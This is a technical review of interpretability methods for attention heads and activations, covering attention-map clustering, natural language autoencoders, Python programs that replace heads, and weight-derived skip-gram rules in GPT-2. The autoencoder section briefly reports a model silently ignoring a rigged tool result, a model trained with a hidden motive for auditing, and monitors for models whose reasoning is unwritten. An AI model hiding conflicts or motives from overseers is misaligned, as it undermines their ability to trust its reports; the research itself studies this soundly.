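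The vision model learns by reconstructing maps that are half hidden. Katzy and colleagues first had to put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise the few tokens with most of the attention dominated the training. After training on 72 million maps, the model could condense any map into 512 numbers. Another program then reduced each head's maps to eight dimensions with UMAP and grouped them by similarity, so the projection may have influenced some of the groups.

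Some groups had familiar shapes, such as the diagonals of induction heads and vertical lines where many positions attend to one token. Others contained nested squares that the researchers had not seen in earlier work. The squares disappeared when the input was random tokens, which suggests that they reflect real processing of code.

The groups also help somewhat in predicting whether the model will make a mistake. A classifier that was given the group of each head's map predicted whether StarCoder2's answer was right with an accuracy of 55% to 60% for variable names and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. Guessing would give 50%. Katzy and colleagues then switched off some of the heads on which the classifier relied most. This produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers on 2,000 line endings, half of which the largest model had originally got right. Switching off too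 many heads made all the originally correct answers wrong.

None of this produces a written description. Katzy and colleagues worked out what the groups were by looking at sample images and comparing them with the literature, and they acknowledge that the method identifies patterns without explaining them.

### Turning internal states into text

Natural language autoencoders produce plenty of sentences but do not describe individual heads. They describe the residual stream at one layer and one position. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives a vector from the stream and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimises the squared distance between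 the original vector h and the reconstruction ĥ, and the researchers report the result as

```
variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

where h̄ is the average vector. Always answering with the average vector would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models, made by Anthropic, reached 0.6 to 0.8. This resembles the 2023 template, except that here the score also trains the explainer.

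The score does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the passages, and they penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from readable text. They also checked whether the two copies were using a private code. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

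In one case, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and was attending back to that instead of to the tool's result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this account.

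The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation could change the model's output. While the model was writing a couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model was about to use. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, had the reconstructor convert both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's internal state. When the added difference was large enough, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

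However, the explanations contain invented details. One quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the couplet's context, but they were not there. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, warns that similar errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch, because there is no text to check them against. The company's researchers look for themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. An automated auditor looking for a hidden motive that they had trained into a model found it 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

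In May 2026 Anthropic considered the autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. By December, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it was running monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, though its interpretability team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team had shifted from trying to explain models completely to more immediate safety work, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss more.

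### Whether prose can be tested

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that prose explanations often need further explanation. For example, it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, or whether a neuron with that description should respond to "the year before 2002". If the neuron ignores 2003, a defender of the description can reply that it never covered 2003, and reinterpreting it this way after every failure would make it impossible to refute.

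Even a loosely worded description can be scored by its predictions, as both Bills and Neo did. If a reader can use it to predict a component's activity on new text, it has some definite content. But Huang and colleagues found that the 2023 scores were a poor test. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed words that the explanation covers, and a search through a large body of text found words that actually excite the neuron. On average, the neurons responded to only 64% of the words their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only half of the words that excited the neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" didn't respond to "Thursday". The researchers had removed ambiguous test sentences, so vague wording can't account for these errors.

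An explanation can score well and still be this inaccurate because the score is computed from only ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does. The explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. Neo and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, since every test prompt strongly activates the neuron and GPT-4 never has to apply the description to ordinary text.

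Better test passages would fix this, but OpenAI had also noted that describing what triggers a neuron leaves out its effects, and better passages would not fix that. Huang and colleagues tested for effects with activation patching. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with the one from a prompt about a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons had the effects implied by their explanations.

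Scoring by prediction also makes the score depend on how the simulator interprets an ambiguous sentence. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's ability to spot patterns instead of the quality of the description. The same sentence could also score differently with another simulator. For the "as" head, simulators might differ on whether sweetness counts as a level. A Python program avoids this problem because its output on "as sweet as" does not depend on a simulator's interpretation.

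## Attention heads rewritten as Python programs

A program for an attention head takes a text and returns a complete attention map, which can replace the head's own map while the model runs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write such programs for four transformers, then swapped the best ones into the models. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of the heads. This would be a large advance on Neo and colleagues' prose descriptions, which were only slightly better than chance.

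The subject models are GPT-2 small and BERT-base, with 144 heads each; TinyLlama-1.1B, with 704; and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with 672. The final library has one program for each of these 1,664 heads.

### From attention maps to code

Hayes and colleagues first ran the models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and recorded every head's attention maps. They chose simple text because it makes a head's attention patterns easier to isolate.

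Full attention maps are too large for a prompt, so a program keeps only the strongest 2.5% of the weights and lists them as pairs of tokens. In a 100-token text, this leaves about 126 of the 5,050 weights. All 100 positions can attend to the first token, so if a head has a strong attention sink there, most of the listed pairs may link to that token. The list may then give the explainer model little information about what else the head does.

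The explainer model, Claude Sonnet 4, received a prompt of about 4,000 tokens with instructions to write a Python function that turns a sentence into an attention map. The function could use NumPy for arithmetic, and spaCy and NLTK for grammatical analysis.

Another program runs each candidate function and compares its map Â with the real map A, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

```
JSD = ½ KL(A ‖ M) + ½ KL(Â ‖ M)      where M = (A + Â) / 2
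```

KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P log(P/Q), which grows as Q becomes a worse guess at P. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical rows of weights and 1 for rows with no overlap. Functions that fail to run get the worst possible score.

The explainer model then revises the best candidate once. It receives the texts on which the function did best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns for each, and writes a new version. Whichever version does better on held-out stories goes into the library.

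The process used fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150, or nine cents per final program. The last step assigns each head the program that fits it best, even if the explainer model wrote it for a different head.

### What a program looks like

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an August 2025 project page that predates the final library, give several examples. One spreads each token's attention evenly over the punctuation that comes after it. In simplified form:

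```python
import string
import numpy as np

def punctuation(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    out = np.zeros((n, n))
    marks = [j for j in range(n)
             if any(c in string.punctuation for c in tokens[j])]
    for i in range(n):
        later = [j for j in marks if j > i]
        for j in later or [i]:
            out[i, j] = 1
    return out / out.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
```

For the five tokens of "Wait, she said.", the function divides the attention of "Wait" equally between the comma and the full stop. The comma, "she" and "said" attend only to the full stop, which attends to itself because no punctuation follows it. This pattern is possible only in a model like BERT, where tokens can attend to later ones.

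Another example uses spaCy to find which words depend on each other grammatically, and makes each pair attend to each other. The function assumes that every word is one token, so if a word splits into three tokens, every later link lands two positions too early. Anyone who reads the code can spot this flaw, but a prose description such as "attends to grammatically related words" would have hidden it.

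The early project also combined several programs into a weighted sum, which suits a head that sends most of its attention to a sink and the rest to more interesting tokens. The 2026 study uses a single program for each head.

### Intersection over union

Hayes and colleagues report how well a program fits a head as intersection over union, or IoU:

```
IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)     (sums over all pairs of positions)
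```

Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The table shows the calculation for one row, in which the head divides its attention among three tokens and the program puts all of its attention on the first.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Program's weight | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
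| Larger of the two | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The program misses a fifth of the attention but still scores 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.11, which penalizes this error even less.

Since the weights in each row add up to one, the IoU depends only on *s*, the share of the attention that the program puts in the right place:

```
IoU = s / (2 − s)
```

For a program that always attends to the first token, *s* is the head's average attention to that token. This program needs only one line of code and doesn't use the text, but it can score very well on a head with a strong attention sink.

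| Head's attention to the first token | IoU of the one-line program |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 57% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 97% | 0.94 |

The 57% row matches the average for GPT-2 small. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, Barbero and colleagues counted more than three-quarters of the heads as strong sinks, and the one-line program would score at least 0.67 on all of them.

IoU includes every row of the attention map, and the top rows raise the score somewhat because they are easy to predict. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first. Ran-Milo and colleagues counted only the second half of each text when they measured sinks, because the early positions would have inflated the result.

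A program may miss the attention that matters most. In the "quietly" example, the head gave 81% of its attention to "The" and 11% to "sat". The one-line program would score 0.68 on that row. But if its predicted weights replaced the real ones, the head's contribution to the score of "quietly" would fall from 0.63 to 0.10, because nearly all of that contribution came from "sat".

One remedy is to delete the first token's column and rescale the remaining weights before comparing the maps. In the three-token example, the real weights would become 0.5 and 0.5. The program's map would have no weight left to compare, so the program would score zero.

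### How well the programs fit

The table gives the average IoU of the best program for each head, and the share of attention that a program with this score places correctly.

| Subject model | Heads | Mean IoU | Equivalent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 82% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.79 | 88% |

Hayes and colleagues compared the programs with three baselines. One puts each token's attention on a random token, another puts all the attention on one random column of the map, and a third spreads it evenly. The best programs did much better than all three in every model. However, none of the baselines always attends to the first token, so the comparison does not show how much the programs add to a description of the sink.

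The scores appear to rise with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a head in a larger model performs a narrower function, which is easier to write as a program. Stronger attention sinks in the larger models would produce the same trend.

The trend is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix describes Llama's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's high-confidence matches, while the averages suggest the opposite.

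Scores vary widely around the averages. The best programs reach an IoU of 0.99, but for a substantial fraction of heads even the best program scores below 0.4, which means it misplaces more than 40% of the attention. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex. In GPT-2, the best match for many heads is a program that attends mainly to the first token.

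The programs tend to fit GPT-2's later layers better than its earlier ones. Attention sinks could also explain this, since they are weaker in the first three layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues left those layers out of their averages for that reason. But when the explainer model sorted the programs into six categories, first-token programs were most common in the early layers, which doesn't fit this explanation.

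The programs fit BERT worst, with low scores for most of its heads. Some programs also predict structure that isn't there, such as a diagonal stripe. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, because they think learning to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides leads to more complex attention. But BERT's scores are not fully comparable with those of the other three models, whose attention is easier to predict at the start of a text because there are few tokens to attend to.

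### Programs that fit other heads better

The program that fits a head best is often one that the explainer model wrote for a different head. On average, the best program in the library fits a head better than the one written for it, but it could not fit worse, because the library includes both.

Hayes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That is plausible, because if 200 programs all send most of the attention to the first token, tiny differences decide which one scores highest, and a head's own program can score slightly lower than another without being wrong. But then the highest-scoring program contains little that is specific to the head.

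Hayes and colleagues note that heads in the same category may behave quite differently. For example, a head may usually attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is like this. Suppose that one token in a hundred follows an apostrophe and that the head's attention is perfectly sharp. The one-line program would put 99% of the attention in the right place and score 0.98, but it would miss the only cases in which the head does much.

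Reassigning programs also makes their labels unreliable. A program's docstring, a short note on what the function does, describes the head for which the explainer model wrote it. A program labelled "attend to the subject of the sentence" might be the best match for another head only because it sends the right amount of attention to the first token. The six categories have the same problem because the explainer model based them on the docstrings.

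### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues then tested the programs by intervention. While a model was running, they replaced a head's attention map with the one its program produced. They kept the head's output-value weights, which still determined what the head wrote for the tokens the program selected. They went through the heads in order of how well their programs fit, starting with the best.

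Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On TinyStories, replacing 25% of the heads with programs increased perplexity by 16%. By comparison, replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern increased its perplexity by more than 1,000%. Programs with a higher IoU increased perplexity less, with a rank correlation stronger than −0.9 in every model.

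The models also answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks about science, everyday physics, social situations and cause and effect. Hayes and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads. They base their claim about how many heads the programs capture on this result.

The comparison with the positional pattern is less impressive than it looks. A head that attends to a sink writes very little, and a program that also attends to the sink preserves this. A pattern that sends the attention elsewhere makes the head write real content at every token, which later layers have never had to process. The program could therefore beat the positional pattern by a huge margin just by attending to the sink in heads that are normally idle.

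A stricter comparison would be to remove the same heads. If removal did no more damage than replacement, the programs would not be preserving anything the model needs.

Some models got slightly better at answering questions after the first few replacements. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the effect of pruning, the removal of parts that a model doesn't need.

### How much a model can lose without showing it

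Other studies show that a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions can fall only slightly even when it gets much worse at predicting text. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how much attention they pay to the token that marks the start of the text, and removed the highest-ranked ones. When they removed a quarter of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

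Three of those tests (HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy) are also among the six that Hayes and colleagues used. On these, removing a quarter of the heads lowered the Llama model's scores by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. Losses this small might not count as a significant decline, so the programs could pass such a test even if they did nothing useful.

However, the replaced heads may not all have been dispensable. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many heads they could switch off while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, within 1% of its original level. The average over 14 models was about 12%, but it was only about 8% in Llama 3.2 3B, one of the four models that Hayes and colleagues studied. This test used a stricter standard and a different benchmark, but its results suggest that the programs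 may preserve something that removing the heads would destroy.

A strong sink also doesn't prove that a head is idle. In four versions of the open model OLMo 2, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off at most about 2% of the heads when they chose those that attended most to the first token. They could switch off between 8% and 21% when they instead chose heads with small outputs, so attention weights alone were a poor guide to which heads mattered.

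### Programs against fixed patterns

Even if a program does better than removing the head, its code may not capture how the head responds to the text, because a fixed pattern might do just as well. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaced each head's attention map with its average over many texts, so that the head collects information from the same positions in the same proportions whatever the words are. Hayes and colleagues did not include this comparison.

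Hassid and colleagues tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They froze each model and trained a small classifier to perform tasks using its internal states. Replacing half of the attention maps with averages had little effect and sometimes improved the results. Replacing all of them reduced performance by 8% on average. The table gives some results for RoBERTa-base with an average map in every head and with every head removed.

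| Task | Original maps | Average maps | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On the name-finding task, the average maps recovered about nine-tenths of the performance lost through removal. A program could therefore do much better than removal even if it reproduced only the positional part of a head's behaviour. The average maps left a larger gap on the grammar task, so that task might better show the benefit of a program that reads the words. Stronger models also lost more performance with the average maps, so such maps might be less adequate in current models.

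These results also complicate the explanation for BERT's low scores. If half of BERT's attention maps can be made constant without much loss on these tasks, much of the detail that the programs fail to reproduce may not matter for the tasks.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tried fixed attention maps in a small model that, like GPT-2, reads from left to right. Halfway through training, they chose the 25% of heads whose maps varied least and gave them fixed maps. Each fixed map gave more weight to certain positions, such as the first, and to certain distances between tokens. By the end of training, perplexity was only 0.77% higher than in an ordinary model.

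That figure is not comparable with the 16% increase from the Python programs, because Li and colleagues' model had half of its training left to adapt. Hayes and colleagues changed finished models, which is a harder test. Li and colleagues also tried patterns built from random preferences, which did almost as well as the averages at up to 25% replacement. A model that can adapt evidently works with quite arbitrary patterns in some of its heads, so low damage after such a replacement is weak evidence that the pattern was a correct description.

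### What is left of the claim

The results support the claim that, for many heads in the three left-to-right models, a short program can predict where most of the attention goes and can replace the head with little damage to the model. This is more modest than the claim that programs capture the role of 30–40% of heads. The strong link between IoU and damage suggests that the score is useful, at least for deciding which heads are safe to replace. It doesn't show that a well-fitting program describes what the head is for, since some of the safest heads to replace may also be the safest to remove.

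A better test would start with heads whose removal clearly harms the model. Researchers could replace each head's attention with the program's output, then with the head's average map, and compare the damage. If the program did less damage, it would have captured an effect of the words that position alone could not explain. They could then disable one condition in the code at a time, such as the check for punctuation, and see whether the advantage disappeared. Running the programs on new text with the first-token column deleted would also show which ones predict more than the attention sink on that token.

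A program that passed these tests would still describe only where the head attends. A full description would also cover what the head writes, which researchers have tried to express as rules computed from a model's weights.

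## Attention rules computed from the weights of GPT-2

In October 2025, Friedman and colleagues published a method that computes rules for attention heads from the weights of GPT-2 small, without using an explainer model. The rules have the form "a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed by 'speaks', makes 'English' more likely". In this example, the city and "speaks" determine where the head attends, and "English" is its output. The method breaks a head's input and output into features, then rearranges the attention formula to obtain the rules.

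### Features in place of vectors

For a given vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes an activation f for every feature on its long list, which is zero for nearly all of them. It then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions d in those proportions:

```
x  ≈  f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + ...
```

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing, such as the word "If".

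For the input side, Friedman and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for GPT-2's residual stream, whose vectors have 768 entries. For the output side, they trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features for each of the 144 heads. They adapted this step from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained autoencoders on whole attention layers and estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. If that is right, a single sentence or program for a head will usually miss some of its roles, and describing the head's output features one at a time makes more sense. The whole-layer features also seem to preserve most of what the layers do. According to *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, a related post, fewer than 20 features per layer were active on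 average, and the reconstructions often recovered more than 80% of the loss, a measure of how well the model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace the real outputs.

### From weights to pairs of features

Take one output feature, with direction u, and ask when it becomes active at position t. The head's output is the sum of what it collects from each earlier position i, weighted by the attention a(t,i). The feature's activation is the dot product of this output with u, with negative results set to zero (the function ReLU). Replacing each input vector with its features gives

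```
activation of u at t  =  ReLU( Σ_i a(t,i) · Σ_k f_k(x_i) · value(k) )

value(k)  =  (W_V d_k) · u
```

The value score of a feature k is how much each unit of k's activation adds to the output feature when the head attends to a position where k is active. The score can be negative.

The attention weights split up in the same way. The score between two positions is a dot product of a query and a key, both of which are now sums over features, so multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

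```
a(t,i)  ∝  exp( Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) · f_k(x_i) · attn(q,k) )

attn(q,k)  =  (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)
```

Here q runs over the features at the current position and k over those at the earlier one. A high attention score means that a token with feature q attends strongly to a token with feature k. (The formulas leave out the usual division by √d and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.)

Neither score depends on text, so a program can compute both once from the weights. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already used this split to find matching pairs of features in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Friedman and colleagues asked whether a program could turn such scores into a general description of a feature, and how well the description would predict the feature on text.

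The main obstacle is that 24,576 features yield about 604 million pairs for each head. The program therefore takes the 100 key features with the highest value scores for the chosen output feature and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. It ranks the resulting 10,000 candidate pairs in one of two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies a pair's value and attention scores. The gradient-based ranking runs the model on a small set of texts and measures how much the output feature's activation would change if a pair's attention score changed slightly.

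### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Suppose the query feature stands for "speaks" and the output feature for "English". If a feature for Canadian cities has a high attention score with "speaks" and a positive value score, the result is a skip-gram rule, which Friedman and colleagues write as [Canadian city] ... [speaks] → English. The dots stand for any number of words in between.

Suppose a separate feature for Montreal also has a high attention score with "speaks" but a negative value score. The head attends to Montreal and makes "English" less likely, which gives the absence rule [Montreal] ... [speaks] ↛ English.

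When both rules match tokens in the same text, they produce a counting rule. Suppose each city receives equal attention, and the value score is +1 for Toronto and Vancouver and −1 for Montreal. For "People in Toronto, Vancouver, and Montreal speak", the attention-weighted sum is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = ⅓, so the output feature is active. With only Toronto and Montreal, the sum is zero and the feature is inactive. The feature is active only when mentions of the other cities outnumber mentions of Montreal.

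The rules computed from GPT-2 are rougher than the illustration with cities. One output feature in the first head of the first layer is active on passages such as "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then". The table lists this feature's highest-scoring pairs, with the product that the weight-based ranking uses.

| Key feature | Value score | Query feature | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
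| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.0082 |
| Both | 0.108 | pos69 | 0.074 | 0.0080 |
| Both | 0.108 | pos81 | 0.073 | 0.0079 |

The first row is the skip-gram rule [If] ... [then], which accounts for most of the feature's behaviour. The scores drop quickly after it, and the last three rows look like noise. The labels "pos69" and "pos81" suggest features for particular positions in the text, which would be past the end of the 64-token test sequences. A ranking based on weights alone doesn't take into account whether a pair ever occurs, whereas the gradient-based ranking does, because a feature that is never active has no effect.

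Many features need a longer list of pairs. Another feature in the same head responds to passages about cars, and its strongest pairs combine "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with query words like "sober", "cruise" and "accelerate". Friedman and colleagues join the whole list with "or", so the feature should be active if any pair matches. But the passages that activate it most strongly are about a vehicle veering off a highway, a new sports sedan and Tesla's Autopilot, and none of the printed excerpts contains "sober", "cruise" or "accelerate". The highest-scoring pairs are therefore not necessarily the ones that activate the feature in its top examples.

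### How "twitter" switches off a feature for web addresses

A third feature in that head is active at the end of web addresses. Its main rule is [://] ... [com], with a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. It is active on the final "com" in "http://video.cnbc.com" but not in "http://twitter.com". The feature for "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" (0.097) but a value score of −0.007.

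That value score is barely negative, so it cannot account for much of the suppression. The suppression comes mainly from "twitter" drawing attention away from "://". If every feature involved has an activation of 10 and no other token receives attention, the attention scores are multiplied by 100, to 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", and the softmax gives "twitter" about six times the weight of "://".

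| | Without "twitter" | With "twitter" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "://" | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Attention to "twitter" | – | 0.86 |
| Contribution of "://" | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| Contribution of "twitter" | – | −0.06 |
| Activation of the output feature | 1.19 | 0.11 |

If the value score of "twitter" were +0.007, the activation would still fall by about four-fifths. Friedman and colleagues' definition of an absence rule requires a negative value score, so it would exclude this case and may exclude some features that suppress the activation almost as well as those it includes.

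Somebody looking at the passages that activate this feature would probably describe it as "ends of web addresses", which fits every one of them. They would miss the exception for Twitter, because an address containing "twitter" doesn't activate the feature and so never makes the list. Adding a random sample of inactive passages hardly helps, since few of them would contain a web address. Similarly, a list full of Toronto and Vancouver suggests a rule about Canadian cities, which wrongly includes Montreal. An explainer model that writes prose from activating examples would miss such exceptions for the same reason, although the weights contain them whether or not anyone has seen an example.

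Counting is hard to spot for a different reason. The relevant word is in plain view, but its number is easy to overlook. One feature in the first layer is active on the word "games", and its activation goes up with repetition:

| Passage | Occurrences of "games" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation about girls who play video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| Memories of bugs in old PC and Nintendo games | 3 | 0.63 |
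| A list of games for Android watches | 2 | 0.58 |
| A team's record in close football games | 2 | 0.51 |

A head can count occurrences of a word only if some other token competes for its attention. If "games" were the only attractive token, one occurrence would receive as much total attention as four. If an attention sink has four times the weight of each "games", the word's combined share is 1/5 for one occurrence, 2/6 for two, 3/7 for three and 4/8 for four. Attention to the sink is therefore useful, because the sink's fixed weight lets the word's share rise with its count. Heads can balance brackets in a similar way, with opposite values for opening and closing brackets.

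Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules and did not measure how common they are.

### How well skip-gram rules predict a feature

For each head, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features and collected their activations on 50,000 sequences of web text. For each feature, they selected the 100 prefixes (passages cut off at the token of interest) with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes with an activation of zero, though the appendix gives 150 of each. They used part of this data to rank pairs by gradient and kept the rest to test the rules, which had to predict whether the feature was active, but not how strongly.

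Precision is the share of "active" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of truly active prefixes that the rules catch. F1 combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The results are plotted as curves for lists of up to about 1,000 pairs. Longer lists generally fit better, and Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Gradient-based lists reached higher recall with fewer rules than weight-based lists, but had lower precision. Part of the precision gap may come from the scoring, which counts a list's precision as 1 if it never predicts "active". A weight-based list with pairs like "Both ... pos69" near the top is more likely to match nothing and so receive that score.

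The early layers do best, with F1 scores of up to about 0.8. Later layers generally score lower and need more rules. Half of the test prefixes are active, so a rule that always predicts "active" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A score of 0.8 is a moderate improvement on this baseline, and any list of rules that scores below 0.67 does worse than the baseline on this measure.

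The choice of prefixes also makes the task easier, as the choice of passages did for OpenAI's 2023 neuron scores. A random passage rarely has "If" and "then" in the right order, so the list gets credit for rejecting it even if its rules are much too broad. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test includes few prefixes that resemble the active ones but leave the feature inactive. Those prefixes would expose a missing absence rule, such as one for a Twitter address. Weak activations, which the test leaves out, might follow other rules.

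### How common absence rules are

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest key and query for each output feature. A program then searched for a distractor, meaning another key feature with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score.

The paper reports the share of features with a distractor in several ways. For the first layer, the abstract gives "over a fourth" and the introduction "over a third", which are compatible but different estimates. Elsewhere, the paper refers to a majority of features without naming a layer. The appendix shows that the share grows towards the later layers, so the lower figures describe the first layer and the majority describes the model as a whole.

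A distractor in the weights may have little effect in practice, because the program only has to find one among 24,576 features, many of which may never appear in the same text as the query. In real text, 5% to 25% of the passages that matched a feature's skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, depending on the layer. The output feature was less active on average in the passages that contained the distractor.

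Friedman and colleagues also tested the distractors for first-layer features by altering text. For each distractor, they found the word that most strongly activates it and added that word one or more times to the start of passages that already matched the skip-gram rule. The average activation fell from a little under 0.5 with no added words to roughly 0.3 with three. This is good evidence that the distractors suppress the features, since it comes from an intervention rather than a pattern in existing text. But any extra word takes some attention and shifts the rest of the passage to later positions. Adding neutral words as a control would show how much of the fall comes from the distractor itself.

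### What the rules leave out

A hundred rules is a long description of one feature. If each of the 2,048 output features in each of the 144 heads needed that many, describing GPT-2 small's attention would take about 29 million rules, not counting the feed-forward layers. A program could store and search such a list, but it wouldn't give a person much more insight than the weights do.

Skip-gram rules also don't specify the distance between tokens. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to an apostrophe only if it is the previous token, but a rule of the form [apostrophe] ... [any word] would match an apostrophe fifty words back. GPT-2 has features for position that could in principle supply the missing condition. But attention depends on the sum over all active pairs, so a positional pair may cancel a pair of words, while each rule includes only one pair.

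The method also assumes that the feature that attracts a head's attention is the one that affects its output. Friedman and colleagues give a counterexample, a feature that is active when the previous word is an adjective. The head that computes this feature attends to the previous word based on position, but its output depends on the word's meaning. No single key feature scores high for both attention and output, so the search for pairs could miss the rule.

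The features also need names. In the first layer, each input vector corresponds to one token and its position, so a program can label a feature "If" by checking which token activates it most. In later layers, the inputs already combine information from many tokens. Substituting the rules of earlier layers would give longer patterns such as [a] ... [b] ... [c] → d, but the lists grow quickly and the feed-forward layers in between do not fit the scheme. The output features have no formal labels in any layer, so a real rule ends in something like "feature 94 of head 0" rather than "English". To find out what that feature represents, someone has to go back to reading examples or ask a language model for a prose label.

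Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that labels based on single tokens suit only a minority of features. They checked whether the ten tokens most closely tied to a feature resemble each other in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and whether the feature's effect concentrates on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that recognise a particular input token were plentiful in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. The exact shares depend on cut-offs they chose by inspection, but the pattern across layers changed little when they used different cut-offs.

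Their results for attention scores are more encouraging. From the weights, they picked out features that should make a token concentrate its attention on very few others in some head of the next layer. They then removed each feature while the model was running and compared the effect with that of removing a similar feature without this property. In every series of tests, removing the selected features changed the head's attention more, by a median factor of at least 43. So one can find features that steer attention from the weights alone, even in models much larger than GPT-2 small.

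### Explaining attention on a single prompt

A rule from Friedman and colleagues is meant to hold on any text. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used the same algebra to study why a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to one particular token in one particular prompt.

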